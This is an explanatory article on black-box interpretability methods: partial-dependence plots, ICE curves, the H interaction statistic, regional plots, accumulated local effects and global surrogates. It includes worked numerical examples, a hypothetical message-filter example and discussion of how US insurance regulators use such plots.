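# Partial-dependence plots and global surrogate models for explaining black-box AI systems

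## Explaining a system from its inputs and outputs

Partial-dependence plots and global surrogate models both explain how a machine-learning system behaves by treating it as a black box. The analyst can send in inputs and record the outputs, but makes no use of the weights, rules or code in between. A partial-dependence (PD) plot is a curve that shows how the system's average output changes as one input is varied. A global surrogate is a second, simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that the analyst trains to imitate the system's outputs and then examines in place of the system.

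Analysts often have no choice but to explain a system from its inputs and outputs. An outside auditor, or a company that rents a model over the internet, may get only the outputs. In other cases the internals are available but don't help much, because the system adds together a thousand decision trees, whose sum is unreadable even though each tree can be read on its own. And some readers would not want to see the internals. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) recommends PD plots to analysts who have to explain a complicated model to management.

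Many systems need no explanation. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, which needs none because engineers can state the goal exactly and check whether the software meets it. People ask for explanations when part of the goal, such as fairness, is hard to specify, or when testing cannot reproduce the conditions of real use.

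### Origins and present use

Global surrogates are older than partial-dependence plots. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. Researchers had already been extracting rules from networks for some years, but many of their methods worked only on networks with a particular architecture or training procedure. TREPAN needed only the network's outputs, and Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it could also work on other opaque systems. The networks they used were tiny by present standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units.

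Partial dependence came out of statistics a few years later, as a secondary part of work on gradient boosting. In *Greedy function approximation*, Friedman (2001) described gradient boosting, which builds an accurate predictor by adding up many small decision trees, and supplied tools for interpreting the result. Friedman's draft of February 1999 had already announced these tools. The plots have long been used beyond gradient boosting. *pdp*, an article about a software package for drawing them, credits them to Friedman and recommends them for black boxes in general.

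Insurance regulators in the United States now routinely encounter PD plots. *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a non-profit organisation that assists state regulators, covers how to examine the models behind insurance prices. Its *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) extends it to car and home insurance models built from many decision trees. Under the appendix, the regulator should obtain at least one plot of each variable's effect. This can be a PD plot, an accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, which is a related method designed for correlated inputs, or a Shapley plot, which divides each prediction among the inputs. The appendix ranks this item as Level 1, meaning that a review cannot properly begin without it.

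In November 2025 an NAIC task force adopted a manual for these reviews. The checklists in NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025) put the same choice of plots under "Essential Information" for tree-based models, but for ordinary neural networks they call for Shapley plots instead. The regulator only reads plots that the insurer has drawn from its own queries. None of this is law. Kloese, Yu and Perez (2024), in *Non-GLM Model Documentation*, repeat the white paper's disclaimer that it cannot change the applicable legal standards, and NAIC (2025) leaves the decision on compliance to each state.

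A letter from a trade association for property and casualty insurers, commenting on the draft manual, supports the use of input-output explanations, though the association did not quite intend it to. In the letter, which NAIC published with the minutes, the association wrote that an insurer could hand over every tree in a model, with its weights, but that there may be thousands of trees and it could not see what a regulator would do with them.

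### Notation and a running example

The black box, f, takes p inputs, x1 to xp, and returns one output. The reference data are n rows, such as past insurance policies or messages, each with a value for every input. An analyst averages over these rows to get a PD curve, and fits a surrogate on them, sometimes with extra generated rows. The rows don't need correct answers attached, because f supplies the outputs. The surrogate comes from a class of models that a person can read in full. Burkart and Huber give the example of decision trees of depth three.

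The running example is a hypothetical messaging service that uses a content filter to decide which messages to block. The filter consists of an encoder, which is a neural network that turns each message into 768 numbers, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into a single output, the log-odds of blocking the message (log-odds are explained under the next heading).

The 768 numbers are an embedding, a list learned in training that represents an input. Nobody decides what the individual numbers stand for. Training adjusts the encoder until the list as a whole is useful for the task, and messages with similar content tend to end up with similar lists. Encoders for images or graph nodes work the same way. Each number is a coordinate. An analyst can also move an embedding along a direction, a weighted combination of coordinates, for example by raising coordinate 12 by 0.3 while lowering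 coordinate 407 by 0.1.

This leaves open which stage of the system f starts from. If f takes the message itself, the analyst can vary things that a moderator would recognise, such as the number of links. If f takes the embedding, then p is 768, x1 is "coordinate 1", and both methods still run. They give the analyst a curve for coordinate 1 or a tree that splits on coordinate 407, but no moderator can say what either of them means. Most of the literature on both methods implicitly assumes inputs that people can interpret, such as driver age in an insurer's model.

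### Choosing the output scale

The analyst has to choose which form of the output to explain before drawing a plot or fitting a surrogate model. The filter's output for a message can be a probability, log-odds, or a class ("block" or "allow").

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability here, not the number of inputs. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. Complementary probabilities have log-odds of opposite sign, so 0.01 gives about −4.6. Effects can add up on this scale because it has no upper or lower limit. For example, two pieces of evidence that each add 2 to the log-odds can together add 4. Effects on a probability can't always be added this way, since two increases of 60 percentage points would take it above 100%.

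Many classifiers compute internally on a scale like this. NAIC's appendix describes tree-based models that sum the values from their trees, then apply the inverse of a link function to convert the total to a prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual link is the log-odds.

The scale used for the output affects whether an analyst finds an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Suppose that a link in a message adds 2 to the filter's log-odds of blocking it, whatever else the message contains. If the log-odds were 0 without the link, the link raises the chance of blocking from 50% to 88%. If they were 4, it raises the chance only from 98.2% to 99.8%. An analyst working in probabilities would therefore report an interaction, while one working in log-odds would report none, and both would be correct.

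Partial dependence is an average, so it also depends on whether the output is expressed as log-odds, a probability or a decision to block. For example, two messages with log-odds of −6 and 2 have a mean of −2, which converts to a blocking probability of 12%. Converting each message's log-odds to a probability before averaging gives 44%. If the filter blocks every message with log-odds above 0, it blocks one of the two, or 50%.

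The choice among these outputs depends on the analyst's question. An operator who asks how many more messages the filter will block should use classes, or probabilities if the filter acts on them at random. Someone who wants to know what evidence the filter weighs will usually do better with log-odds, which show changes clearly even for messages the filter is nearly certain about. Classes hide the most because they change only when a message crosses the threshold, so an input with a steady influence on every message can seem to have no effect if few messages lie near the threshold. Some systems return only the class, which leaves the analyst no choice, and TREPAN worked from classes alone.

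An analyst who sees all the plots before choosing a scale can pick the one that supports the more appealing interpretation. This is the usual reason in statistics for making such choices in advance.

### Global and local explanations

*Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, a textbook chapter, defines global methods as those that describe a model's average behaviour. Local methods explain a single output. Burkart and Huber observe that loan applicants rarely ask for reasons when they are approved, but want them when they are rejected. A rejected applicant therefore needs a local explanation, as does a user of the messaging service whose message has vanished. Global methods suit the operator who wants to know what the filter responds to in general.

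PD plots and global surrogates are tools for the operator, and they can mislead the user. For example, links may raise the log-odds on average but have nothing to do with why the filter blocked a particular message. The checklist for neural networks in the NAIC minutes covers both needs, with Shapley plots by variable and, for the ten records with the worst scores, plots that break down each prediction separately.

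The method averages over the reference data, so the same filter can produce quite different curves for a week of customer-service messages and a week of teenagers' group chats. A global explanation therefore depends on both f and the reference data, and a reader who doesn't know which rows were used has no good way to check it.

### The model and the world

All of this describes f rather than the world that f learned from. If the PD curve for links rises, the filter gives higher scores, on average, to messages with more links. The curve doesn't show whether such messages are more harmful, since it could also rise because the people who labelled the training data were prejudiced against links.

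Craven and Shavlik scored each extracted tree on accuracy, the share of test cases it classified correctly, and on fidelity, the share on which it gave the same answer as the network. One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The tree for this task had an accuracy of 87.6% and a fidelity of only 85.7%. Although it classified DNA respectably, it differed from the network on about one case in seven, which its accuracy alone would not have shown.

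An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and treat a model of the world as a model of f. Kloese and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who wants significance tests for a complicated pricing model might look at a standard regression built to resemble it as closely as possible. That can be useful, but a regression fitted to the insurance data rather than to the complicated model's outputs is not a surrogate, because its coefficients describe the data. Kloese and colleagues warn that the regression's significance tests may lose their relevance when its coefficients differ radically from those of the model under review.

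The regulators' guidance slightly blurs the distinction between a model's predictions and actual outcomes. NAIC asks for plots of the relationship between each variable and the target, which in insurance is something like the frequency or cost of claims. A PD plot shows the relationship between the variable and the model's prediction of the target. In a separate item in the same appendix, ranked one level lower, NAIC asks for evidence that the model's fitted averages match the observed averages for each variable. That comparison is needed to connect the PD curve with actual claims.

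An analyst who changes one input to the model f while holding the others fixed is running an experiment on f. If the output changes, the analyst can fairly say that the change in the input caused it. But this doesn't show that changing the same factor in the world would change the real outcome. Burkart and Huber note that models learn from correlations while people look for causes, and that showing people which inputs matter still gives them a sense of causality.

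As a compromise, NAIC requires the insurer to offer a rational explanation for each relationship in the plots, but says that proving causation is "neither practical nor expected". In 2025 one of the insurers' associations objected to a similar requirement in the checklist for simpler regression models. It argued that correlation with losses is what justifies including a variable, and that asking for a rationale introduces subjective judgement into the analysis. NAIC staff disagreed in margin notes on the published draft and wanted to keep the requirement. The objection has some merit, because a determined person can find a plausible explanation for almost any curve. But if nobody can find one, that is a fair reason to suspect the data or the model. The appendix uses the requirement in roughly this way, advising closer scrutiny where no rational explanation is available.

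## How to build and read a partial-dependence plot

### Definition and algorithm

To define partial dependence, divide the inputs of the black box f into the one under study, xS, and all the others together, xC. The partial dependence of f on xS is the expected output when the analyst fixes xS at a chosen value and lets xC vary as it does in the population. The analyst has only the n rows of reference data, so in practice the expectation becomes an average:

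PD(xS) = (1/n) × Σ f(xS, xC,i)

The sum runs over rows i = 1 to n, and xC,i stands for the other inputs of row i. xS can also hold two inputs, which gives a surface instead of a curve.

Suppose the messaging service wants to know how the number of links in a message affects the filter's log-odds of blocking it. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the input, here the number of links.
2. Lay a grid of values to try. A quantile grid takes the values that cut the reference data into equal shares, for example the link counts below which 5%, 10%, 15% of the messages fall, and so on.
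3. Write the first grid value into the links column of every row and leave the other columns alone. If f reads the message itself, this means editing every message until it has that number of links.
4. Query f on all n altered rows and average the outputs. This gives one point of the curve.
5. Repeat for the other grid values and join the points.

A quantile grid puts most of its points where most of the data are. If the grid were evenly spaced, a single message with 200 links would put 20 points about ten links apart, and the curve wouldn't show how the prediction changes between no links and one. Counts produce repeated quantiles (half of the messages may have no links), and the analyst drops the repeats.

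Categorical inputs need no grid. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. To get the value for summer, the analyst changes the season of every day in the data to summer and averages the predictions. Repeating this for the other three seasons gives four averages in all, which can be shown in a bar chart.

Computing the plot takes one model query per row at each grid point. Twenty grid points and 10,000 messages take 200,000 queries, which is trivial for a small model on the analyst's own machine but can be expensive for a model rented by the query. Friedman suggested using a subsample of the rows, though this makes the average less exact. Molnar and Freiesleben count this sampling error, along with the changes that come from refitting the model, among the reasons PD estimates vary.

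Friedman also gave a shortcut for decision trees that needs no queries. The program starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. Where the tree splits on xS, it follows the branch for the chosen value. Where the tree splits on another input, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight on each by the share of training rows that went that way. The weighted average of the leaf values it reaches is the partial dependence. An insurer can use this method on its own trees, but an outside auditor who sees only outputs can't.

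### A calculation by hand

Let f = 1 + 2x1 + x2 + 3x1x2. The reference data have four rows, with x2 equal to 0, 0, 1 and 1. The grid values for x1 are 0 and 1.

| Row | x2 | f when x1 = 0 | f when x1 = 1 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

The last line of the table gives the PD curve, which is 1.5 at x1 = 0 and 5 at x1 = 1. The table omits each row's original x1 value because the algorithm overwrites it.

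Each of the four lines above it is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows the output for a single row as one input varies. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting these curves instead of only their average. Here, two curves rise by 2 and two rise by 5. The PD curve rises by the average, 3.5, although no single row's output rises by that amount.

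The rise also depends on which rows are in the reference data. For this f, it equals 2 plus three times the mean of x2. If three of the four rows had x2 = 1, the PD curve would rise by 4.25, even though f would be the same.

### When the average is exact

There is one important case in which the average loses nothing. Suppose f is additive in xS, meaning that it is the sum of a part that depends only on xS and a part that depends only on the other inputs:

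f = g(xS) + h(xC)

When this form is substituted into the estimator, every row contributes the same g(xS), so that part averages to g(xS). The average of the h values doesn't depend on xS, so it is a constant. The PD curve is therefore g(xS) plus a constant, and has exactly the shape of the input's true effect in f. The ICE curves also have this shape and differ only in height, so they are parallel.

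The result holds only on a scale where f is additive. In the earlier example, a link adds 2 to any message's log-odds, so the PD curve rises by exactly 2 on that scale for any reference data. On the probability scale, the rise depends on which messages the data contain.

Friedman makes a similar claim for products. If f = g(xS) × h(xC), then the partial dependence equals g(xS) times the average of h, so the curve again has the right shape up to a constant factor, unless that factor is zero.

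### How averaging hides an effect

If f = x1x2, and x2 is −1 in half of the rows and 1 in the other half, the ICE curves for x1 are straight lines, half with a slope of −1 and half with a slope of 1. Their average is zero at every value of x1, so the PD curve is flat. Changing x1 changes the output for every row, but an analyst who saw only the PD curve might conclude that f does not depend on x1.

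This happens with fitted models too. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 rows in which the outcome falls by 5 for each unit increase in X2 when a third input, X3, is negative, and rises by 5 when it isn't. They fitted a boosted tree model to the data, and its PD curve for X2 was nearly flat. The ICE plot showed one bundle of lines rising and another falling.

Goldstein and colleagues also give a clinical example, with 156 patients from a depression trial who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. A standard linear analysis had found no significant difference between the treatments. They fitted a flexible tree-based model with treatment and 37 other inputs, and its PD plot for treatment was also flat, but the curves for individual patients crossed. Switching from therapy to the drug raised the predicted depression score by up to 3 points for some patients and lowered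 it by as much for others, a spread of almost 20% of the observed range. Married patients generally had better predicted outcomes with therapy, and unmarried patients with paroxetine. A doctor who relied on the PD plot would have concluded that the choice of treatment didn't affect the model's predictions.

Cancellation can also leave a sloped line. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) illustrates ICE curves with the function sin(x1 + x2) + x1. If x2 is spread evenly over a full cycle of the sine, the waves cancel and the PD curve for x1 is a straight line with a slope of 1. Each ICE curve, however, alternates between steep and level stretches, which fall in different places for different rows. The sloped line is arguably more dangerous than a flat one because readers are less likely to question it.

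### ICE curves

ICE curves are the easiest remedy because the analyst already has them from computing the PD curve, which is their average. If the ICE curves are parallel, f is additive in that input, at least over the values the analyst tried, but if their shapes differ, the input interacts with another input.

Differences in height can make differences in shape hard to see, so Goldstein and colleagues offer two variants. A centred ICE plot shifts every curve to start from zero at the lowest value of the input, so the right-hand edge shows the total change for each row. A derivative ICE plot draws the slope of each curve, with the standard deviation of the slopes underneath. In a random forest that predicts house prices in districts of Boston, the PD curve for the age of the houses was nearly flat. The centred plot showed that age raised the predicted price in some districts and lowered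 it in others, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices. The derivative plot showed that the slopes were all close to zero below an age of about 60, while above it some were positive and others negative.

The curves don't show which other input is responsible. To find out, Goldstein and colleagues colour them by the value of a second input. In the Boston example, they coloured each district's curve by its average number of rooms, and the rising curves belonged mostly to districts with larger homes. This works if the analyst guesses the right input, which may take many tries when there are 40.

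*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026), which proposes a more readable kind of model, argues more broadly that many ICE curves on one plot turn into a "spaghetti plot", and that to summarize them the analyst has to choose and justify a further way of combining them. It also argues that ICE curves don't indicate whether the function is additive or multiplicative. That goes too far in the additive case, since additive functions produce parallel curves, but it's fair otherwise, because tangled curves show that there is an interaction but reveal little about its form.

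*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that apparent differences between patients' curves can come from noise, overfitting or limited data. This warning applies to conclusions about the patients themselves. If f always gives the same output for the same input, its ICE curves contain no noise, and when they cross, f does treat the rows differently. But it may have learned to do so from chance patterns in the training data, a real possibility with 156 patients and 37 other inputs.

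Goldstein and colleagues devised a visual test for interactions. They fit a purely additive model to the data, shuffle its errors to create new outcomes that contain no interaction, and retrain the black box on those outcomes. They do this 19 times, then hide the real ICE plot among the 19 fakes. A viewer who picks out the real one has evidence of an interaction at the 5% level. The depression plot was easy to pick out, but a plot for the acidity of white wine was much harder, so the evidence there was modest. Because the test requires retraining the model, anyone who can only query the model can't use it.

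### Two inputs at once

An analyst who suspects that two inputs interact can overwrite both columns together and average as before to get a two-way PD surface, usually drawn as a heat map or contour plot. For f = x1x2, the surface is x1x2, which shows the effect that vanished from the one-way curve. The output rises with x1 where x2 is positive and falls with x1 where x2 is negative.

Friedman used two-variable partial-dependence surfaces on a model that predicts the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemistry. Gallium and zirconium were the most influential inputs. The surface for the pair showed an interaction that a separate curve for each element could not have shown. The prediction hardly depended on either element when the other was at its lowest, and the effect of each grew as the other increased.

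A two-way partial-dependence plot needs a two-dimensional grid, so 20 values of each input and 10,000 rows take 4 million queries. The number of pairs also grows quickly, to 190 for 20 inputs. Two-way surfaces can still miss interactions among three inputs. If f = x1x2x3 and each input is −1 or 1 equally often, independently of the others, then all three two-way surfaces are flat.

### The H statistic

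With 190 surfaces to choose from, it helps to have a number that shows which are worth drawing. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, supplied one. They start from the fact that if inputs j and k don't interact, their two-way surface is just the sum of their one-way curves, once the analyst has shifted all three to have a mean of zero. The H statistic measures how far this fails:

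H²jk = Σ [PDjk(xij, xik) − PDj(xij) − PDk(xik)]² / Σ PDjk(xij, xik)²

Both sums run over the rows, and xij is the value of input j in row i. H² is the share of the surface's variance that the two curves leave unexplained. It is 0 when the two inputs don't interact and 1 when the surface comes entirely from their interaction, as with f = x1x2 in a balanced sample.

In the earlier example, f = 1 + 2x1 + x2 + 3x1x2, the rows (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give outputs of 1, 3, 2 and 7, with a mean of 3.25. The centred surface takes the values −2.25, −0.25, −1.25 and 3.75, whose squares add up to 20.75. The centred PD curves take the values −1.75 and 1.75 for x1, and −1.25 and 1.25 for x2. Subtracting both curves from the centred surface leaves 0.75 or −0.75 in every row, and these squares add up to 2.25. So H² = 2.25/20.75, or about 0.11, and H is about 0.33.

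Friedman and Popescu also define a version for one input against all the others together:

H²j = Σ [f(xi) − PDj(xij) − PD\j(xi\j)]² / Σ f(xi)²

Here f is also centred, and PD\j is the partial dependence on every input except j. They compute this version first to find the inputs that interact with any others, then check pairs only for those inputs. It also detects the interaction in f = x1x2x3, which the pairwise version doesn't detect for any pair. In a simulated data set with 100 inputs, five of which interacted, the procedure correctly identified those five among the ten inputs whose results they show.

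The main weakness of H is its denominator. If the 2x1 in the example becomes 10x1, the interaction is still 3x1x2, but the surface varies much more, and H² drops from 0.11 to 0.016. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) prove in *REPID* that the statistic depends on the separate effects of the two inputs. In one of their simulations, where those effects were small, H was close to 1 for two different pairs even though one interaction was twice as strong as the other. Friedman and Popescu had already proposed dividing by the variance of f's whole output instead. All pairs then share a denominator, so the separate effects can no longer change how the pairs rank.

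There is also no agreed value above which H counts as large. Friedman and Popescu compare H with the values they get when they retrain the model on artificial data without interactions, much as in the visual test for ICE plots. That comparison tests for interactions in the world. An analyst who only wants to know about f can take any H clearly above zero to mean that f contains an interaction, but still has to judge whether it is big enough to matter.

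### Regional plots

H measures the strength of an interaction but doesn't show how it changes the curve. ICE curves show that a feature's effect varies across the data, but not why. Regional plots combine the two by splitting the reference data into groups with similarly shaped ICE curves and drawing one PD curve for each group.

Some earlier methods clustered the ICE curves first and looked for a rule to describe each cluster afterwards. Herbinger and colleagues found that this could produce overlapping rules and clusters that still mixed curves of different shapes. Their own method, REPID, looks for the rule directly:

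1. Shift every ICE curve for the chosen input so that its mean is zero. This removes differences in height, which have nothing to do with interaction.
2. At each grid point, add up the squared distances between the curves and their average. Sum these over the grid to get a total for how much the curves disagree.
3. Try every possible split on every other input, such as "x3 at most 0.5". For each one, compute the total separately within the two groups and add the results.
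4. Keep the split with the lowest sum, and repeat within each group until further splits bring little improvement.

In the example with four rows, the shifted curves for x1 run from −1 to 1 when x2 = 0 and from −2.5 to 2.5 when x2 = 1. Their average runs from −1.75 to 1.75. Each of the four curves is 0.75 away from the average at both grid points, so the total disagreement is 8 × 0.75² = 4.5. After a split on x2, the curves within each group are identical and the total disagreement is zero. The analyst then reports two curves, one rising by 2 and the other by 5, and each matches every row in its group.

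Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on a random forest trained on 500 simulated rows, in which the effect of x2 depended strongly on x3 and more weakly on x1. The first split was on x3 and removed 83.5% of the disagreement. The next two splits, both on x1, brought the total to 97.5%.

Results on real data are less clear-cut. For a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the PD curve for age falls until about age 20 and then levels off. REPID split the passengers by sex, class, fare and port of embarkation. The predicted chance of survival drops sharply between early childhood and the twenties for men in the middle and lower classes, but stays high at every age for women who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare. The splits removed 64% of the disagreement, so the regional curves are better than the single curve but still average over considerable differences.

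REPID finds separate groups for each input, which makes the plots awkward to compare. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, generalise it to GADGET, which adds up the disagreement over several inputs and finds one set of groups for all of them. GADGET also works with ALE and Shapley plots, which helps when inputs are correlated. They tested GADGET on a small neural network trained on data in which the effect of x1 was 3 when x3 was positive and −3 otherwise. The PD curve for x1 was almost flat. GADGET split the data once, at x3 = −0.003, which removed 98.6% of the disagreement for x1.

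Both methods can split only on inputs that the analyst gives them. If the filter treats links differently in German and English messages, and the reference data have no column for language, no split will separate the two languages. Both methods also choose one split at a time, which can fail on an interaction among three inputs. With f = x1x2x3 and balanced data, splitting on x2 or x3 alone leaves the curves for x1 as mixed as before, so a program that stops when a split brings no improvement would stop before making any split.

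The analyst also has to decide how many groups to use. More groups fit the ICE curves better but are harder to understand. A few large groups usually make the better explanation, even if the curves within them still disagree somewhat, provided that the analyst states how much they disagree. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds the groups into the model itself. It uses the disagreement between PD-based effects only to find the regions, and makes its predictions with a separate additive model.

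### How to read the plot

It's best to read the vertical axis first. The distance between the curve's lowest and highest points is the most the average output changes over the grid, in units of the output. Plotting software often stretches each curve to fill its frame, so a change of 0.02 in the log-odds can look as large as a change of 2. Friedman drew the garnet plots on different vertical scales and warned readers of this in the caption. It's safer to compare inputs with all their curves drawn on one scale.

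The next thing to read is the shape of the curve. In the textbook's bicycle model, predicted rentals rise with temperature up to about 20°C, level off, and dip slightly around 30°C. They begin to fall with humidity only above 60%. Small jags matter less, particularly in tree-based models, whose output moves in steps. When the textbook compares a random forest with a logistic regression on the same penguin data, the forest's curves are much more jagged, but both models show that heavier penguins are less likely to be female.

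The next step is to check how much data lies under the curve. Friedman marked the deciles of the input along the bottom of each plot, and many packages now draw a small tick for every row. In the bicycle model, predicted rentals stop falling once the wind passes 25 km/h. The data contain few such days, so the model probably never learned how strong winds affect rentals, and the flat stretch is weak evidence that they don't deter cyclists.

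Ticks along the axis may not show a gap that affects only some rows. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each ICE curve at the row's real value, which shows how far the rest of the curve is from that value. In their wine model, the predicted score of many low-alcohol wines falls as pH rises and then turns upwards. The upward part has no dots because the training data had no low-alcohol wines in that pH range, so the rise probably comes from the pattern the model learned for stronger wines.

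A flat line means that the average output, over these rows and on this scale, is the same at every grid point, but f may still depend on the input. Opposite effects may cancel, the effect may lie beyond the ends of the grid or between two of its points, or the output may be a class that seldom changes. If all the ICE curves are flat too, the evidence that f doesn't depend on the input is much stronger, because no row's output changes at any value the analyst tried. Even so, other reference data might contain rows whose output does change.

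In the insurance reviews described earlier, a PD plot alone can meet the NAIC requirement. If a pricing model raised premiums for one group of drivers as a variable increased but lowered them for another, the reviewer could receive a flat line and see no reason to ask about it. The ICE curves would show the opposing effects, and an insurer that drew the plot by querying its model has already computed those curves.

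## What to do when inputs are correlated

When the analyst overwrites a column to draw a PD curve, some of the resulting rows could never occur. Suppose a simpler version of the messaging service's filter reads two columns, the number of links in a message and its length in characters. When the analyst writes 20 into the links column, a row can describe a twelve-character message with 20 links. The filter still returns log-odds for that row, and they count as much in the average as those of any real message.

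Extrapolation means querying the black box at input combinations that the reference data hardly contain. Users will rarely, if ever, receive those outputs, and if the training data had the same gap, training barely constrained f's outputs there. The problem is old but unsolved. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* lists highly correlated inputs among the constraints that often cause difficulty for explanation methods.

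Extrapolation can occur even when the correlation coefficient is low. If x1 is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and x2 always equals x1², their correlation is zero, but setting x1 to 1 in a row where x2 is 0 still creates a combination that never occurs.

### Two models that agree on every real row

Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and spread evenly from −1 to 1. One model returns x1x2 and another returns x1². The two outputs are identical on every real row, so no test on real rows could tell the models apart.

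The PD curve for x1 is flat for the model x1x2, because it equals x1 times the average of x2, which is zero. For the model x1², the curve is a parabola. This difference comes entirely from rows the analyst made up, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = −0.75.

Both curves describe f accurately, and they differ because the two functions differ. But if the messaging service replaced one model with the other, no user would notice. An analyst studying how the system treats its users would still get a flat line before the change and a parabola after it.

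### Plots of the conditional average

The obvious remedy is to use only real rows. To find the curve's value at x1 = 0.5, the analyst averages the outputs of f over the rows whose x1 is already close to 0.5. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, call the result an M plot, short for marginal plot, and warn that some software uses the same name for PD plots.

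In the example with equal inputs, the M plot for x1 is a parabola for both models, as it should be if only real rows matter. But the M plot for x2 is also a parabola for both models, which is misleading for the model x1² because it doesn't use x2. Rows with a large x2 also have a large x1, so the plot shows x1's effect as if it were x2's.

When inputs are correlated, an M plot, which shows the average prediction among rows with each value of one input, also picks up the effects of the other inputs. For f = x1 + x2², the average at a given x1 is x1 plus the average of x2² among rows with that x1. Apley and Zhu compare this with omitted variable bias in regression, where leaving out one variable distorts the apparent effect of another. They fitted a decision tree to data from this function, with x1 and x2 strongly correlated, and the M plots for the two inputs were close to each other even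 though the true effect of x1 is a straight line and that of x2 is a parabola.

An M plot shows the outputs that rows with a given x1 typically receive. It suits the comparison of fitted with observed averages that the NAIC appendix requires of insurers, but it can't show which input is affecting f's output.

### Accumulated local effects

ALE keeps the real rows but averages changes in the output instead of the output itself. For a numerical input, the algorithm has five steps:

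1. Bin. Divide the range of the input into K intervals with edges z0, z1, up to zK. Apley and Zhu place the edges at quantiles, so that each interval holds about the same number of rows.
2. Difference. For each row, query f twice, once with the input moved to the upper edge of the row's own interval and once with it moved to the lower edge. Subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
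4. Accumulate. Add up the averages from the left, so that the curve at a given value is the sum over all intervals up to that point.
5. Centre. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the rows is zero.

As a formula, before centring,

ALE(x) = Σk (1/nk) × Σi [f(zk, xC,i) − f(zk−1, xC,i)]

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains x, the inner sum runs over the nk rows in interval k, and xC,i again stands for the other inputs of row i. Subtraction removes the effects of correlated inputs. For f = x1 + x2², the outputs of both queries for a row include the same x2² term, which cancels and leaves only the change in x1.

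The table applies this to the pair of models with equal inputs, using four intervals and one row in each.

| Interval for x1 | Row (x1 = x2) | Difference, x1x2 | Running total | Difference, x1² | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| −0.5 to 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

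Each running total applies at the upper edge of its interval. For x1, the totals lie exactly on x²/2 − 1/2 for the model x1x2 and on x² − 1 for the model x1², so up to a constant the ALE curves are x²/2 and x². For x2, the curves are x²/2 and a flat line. In each model, the curves for the two inputs add up to the parabola that the real rows follow. ALE splits this parabola evenly between the inputs when f uses both, and attributes all of it to x1 when f uses only x1.

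PD and ALE plots have the same shape when the inputs are independent. They also have the same shape when f is additive, however strongly the inputs are correlated. If their shapes differ by more than sampling error, then f contains an interaction involving the plotted input.

ALE also needs fewer model queries than PD. It takes two per row, however many intervals there are, so 10,000 messages require 20,000 queries, compared with 200,000 for a PD curve with 20 grid points. A two-way ALE plot takes four queries per row, or 40,000 in total, compared with 4 million for a two-way PD surface. Apley and Zhu timed both methods on a laptop with a small neural network, 17,393 rows and 100 intervals. Each ALE plot took less than a second, while a PD curve took about five seconds and a two-way PD surface about eight minutes.

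A two-way ALE plot shows only the interaction between two inputs, because the program takes differences of differences across the cells of a grid and then subtracts the one-way effects. In Apley and Zhu's model of hourly bicycle rentals, around midnight the plot for hour and weather rises as the weather worsens. Once they added the one-way effects back, the plot showed lower predicted rentals in worse weather at every hour. When two inputs are strongly correlated, many cells of the grid contain no rows, and the surface there is guesswork.

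### How well ALE works on correlated data

Apley and Zhu tested ALE on 200 rows scattered tightly around the line x2 = x1, with an outcome of x1 + x2². They fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree's PD curve for x1 was much too high at low values, because the tree overestimated the outcome in the corner where x1 is low and x2 is high, which contained no rows. The ALE curves came close to the true effects, a straight line for x1 and a parabola for x2.

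They then added noise to the outcome, switched to a small neural network, and repeated the whole procedure on 50 fresh data sets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the PD curves were of little use. The networks still predicted very well, explaining between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance in cross-validation, when the noise limited the best possible model to an expected 97.2% or so. High accuracy on held-out rows therefore doesn't show that a PD curve is reliable, because held-out rows have the same gaps as the training rows.

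Both tests compare the curves with the function that generated the data. This is the right standard for someone who wants to use f to learn about the world. An auditor of the tree would instead compare the curves with the tree's own predictions. The tree returns high values in the empty corner, and its PD curve correctly reflects them.

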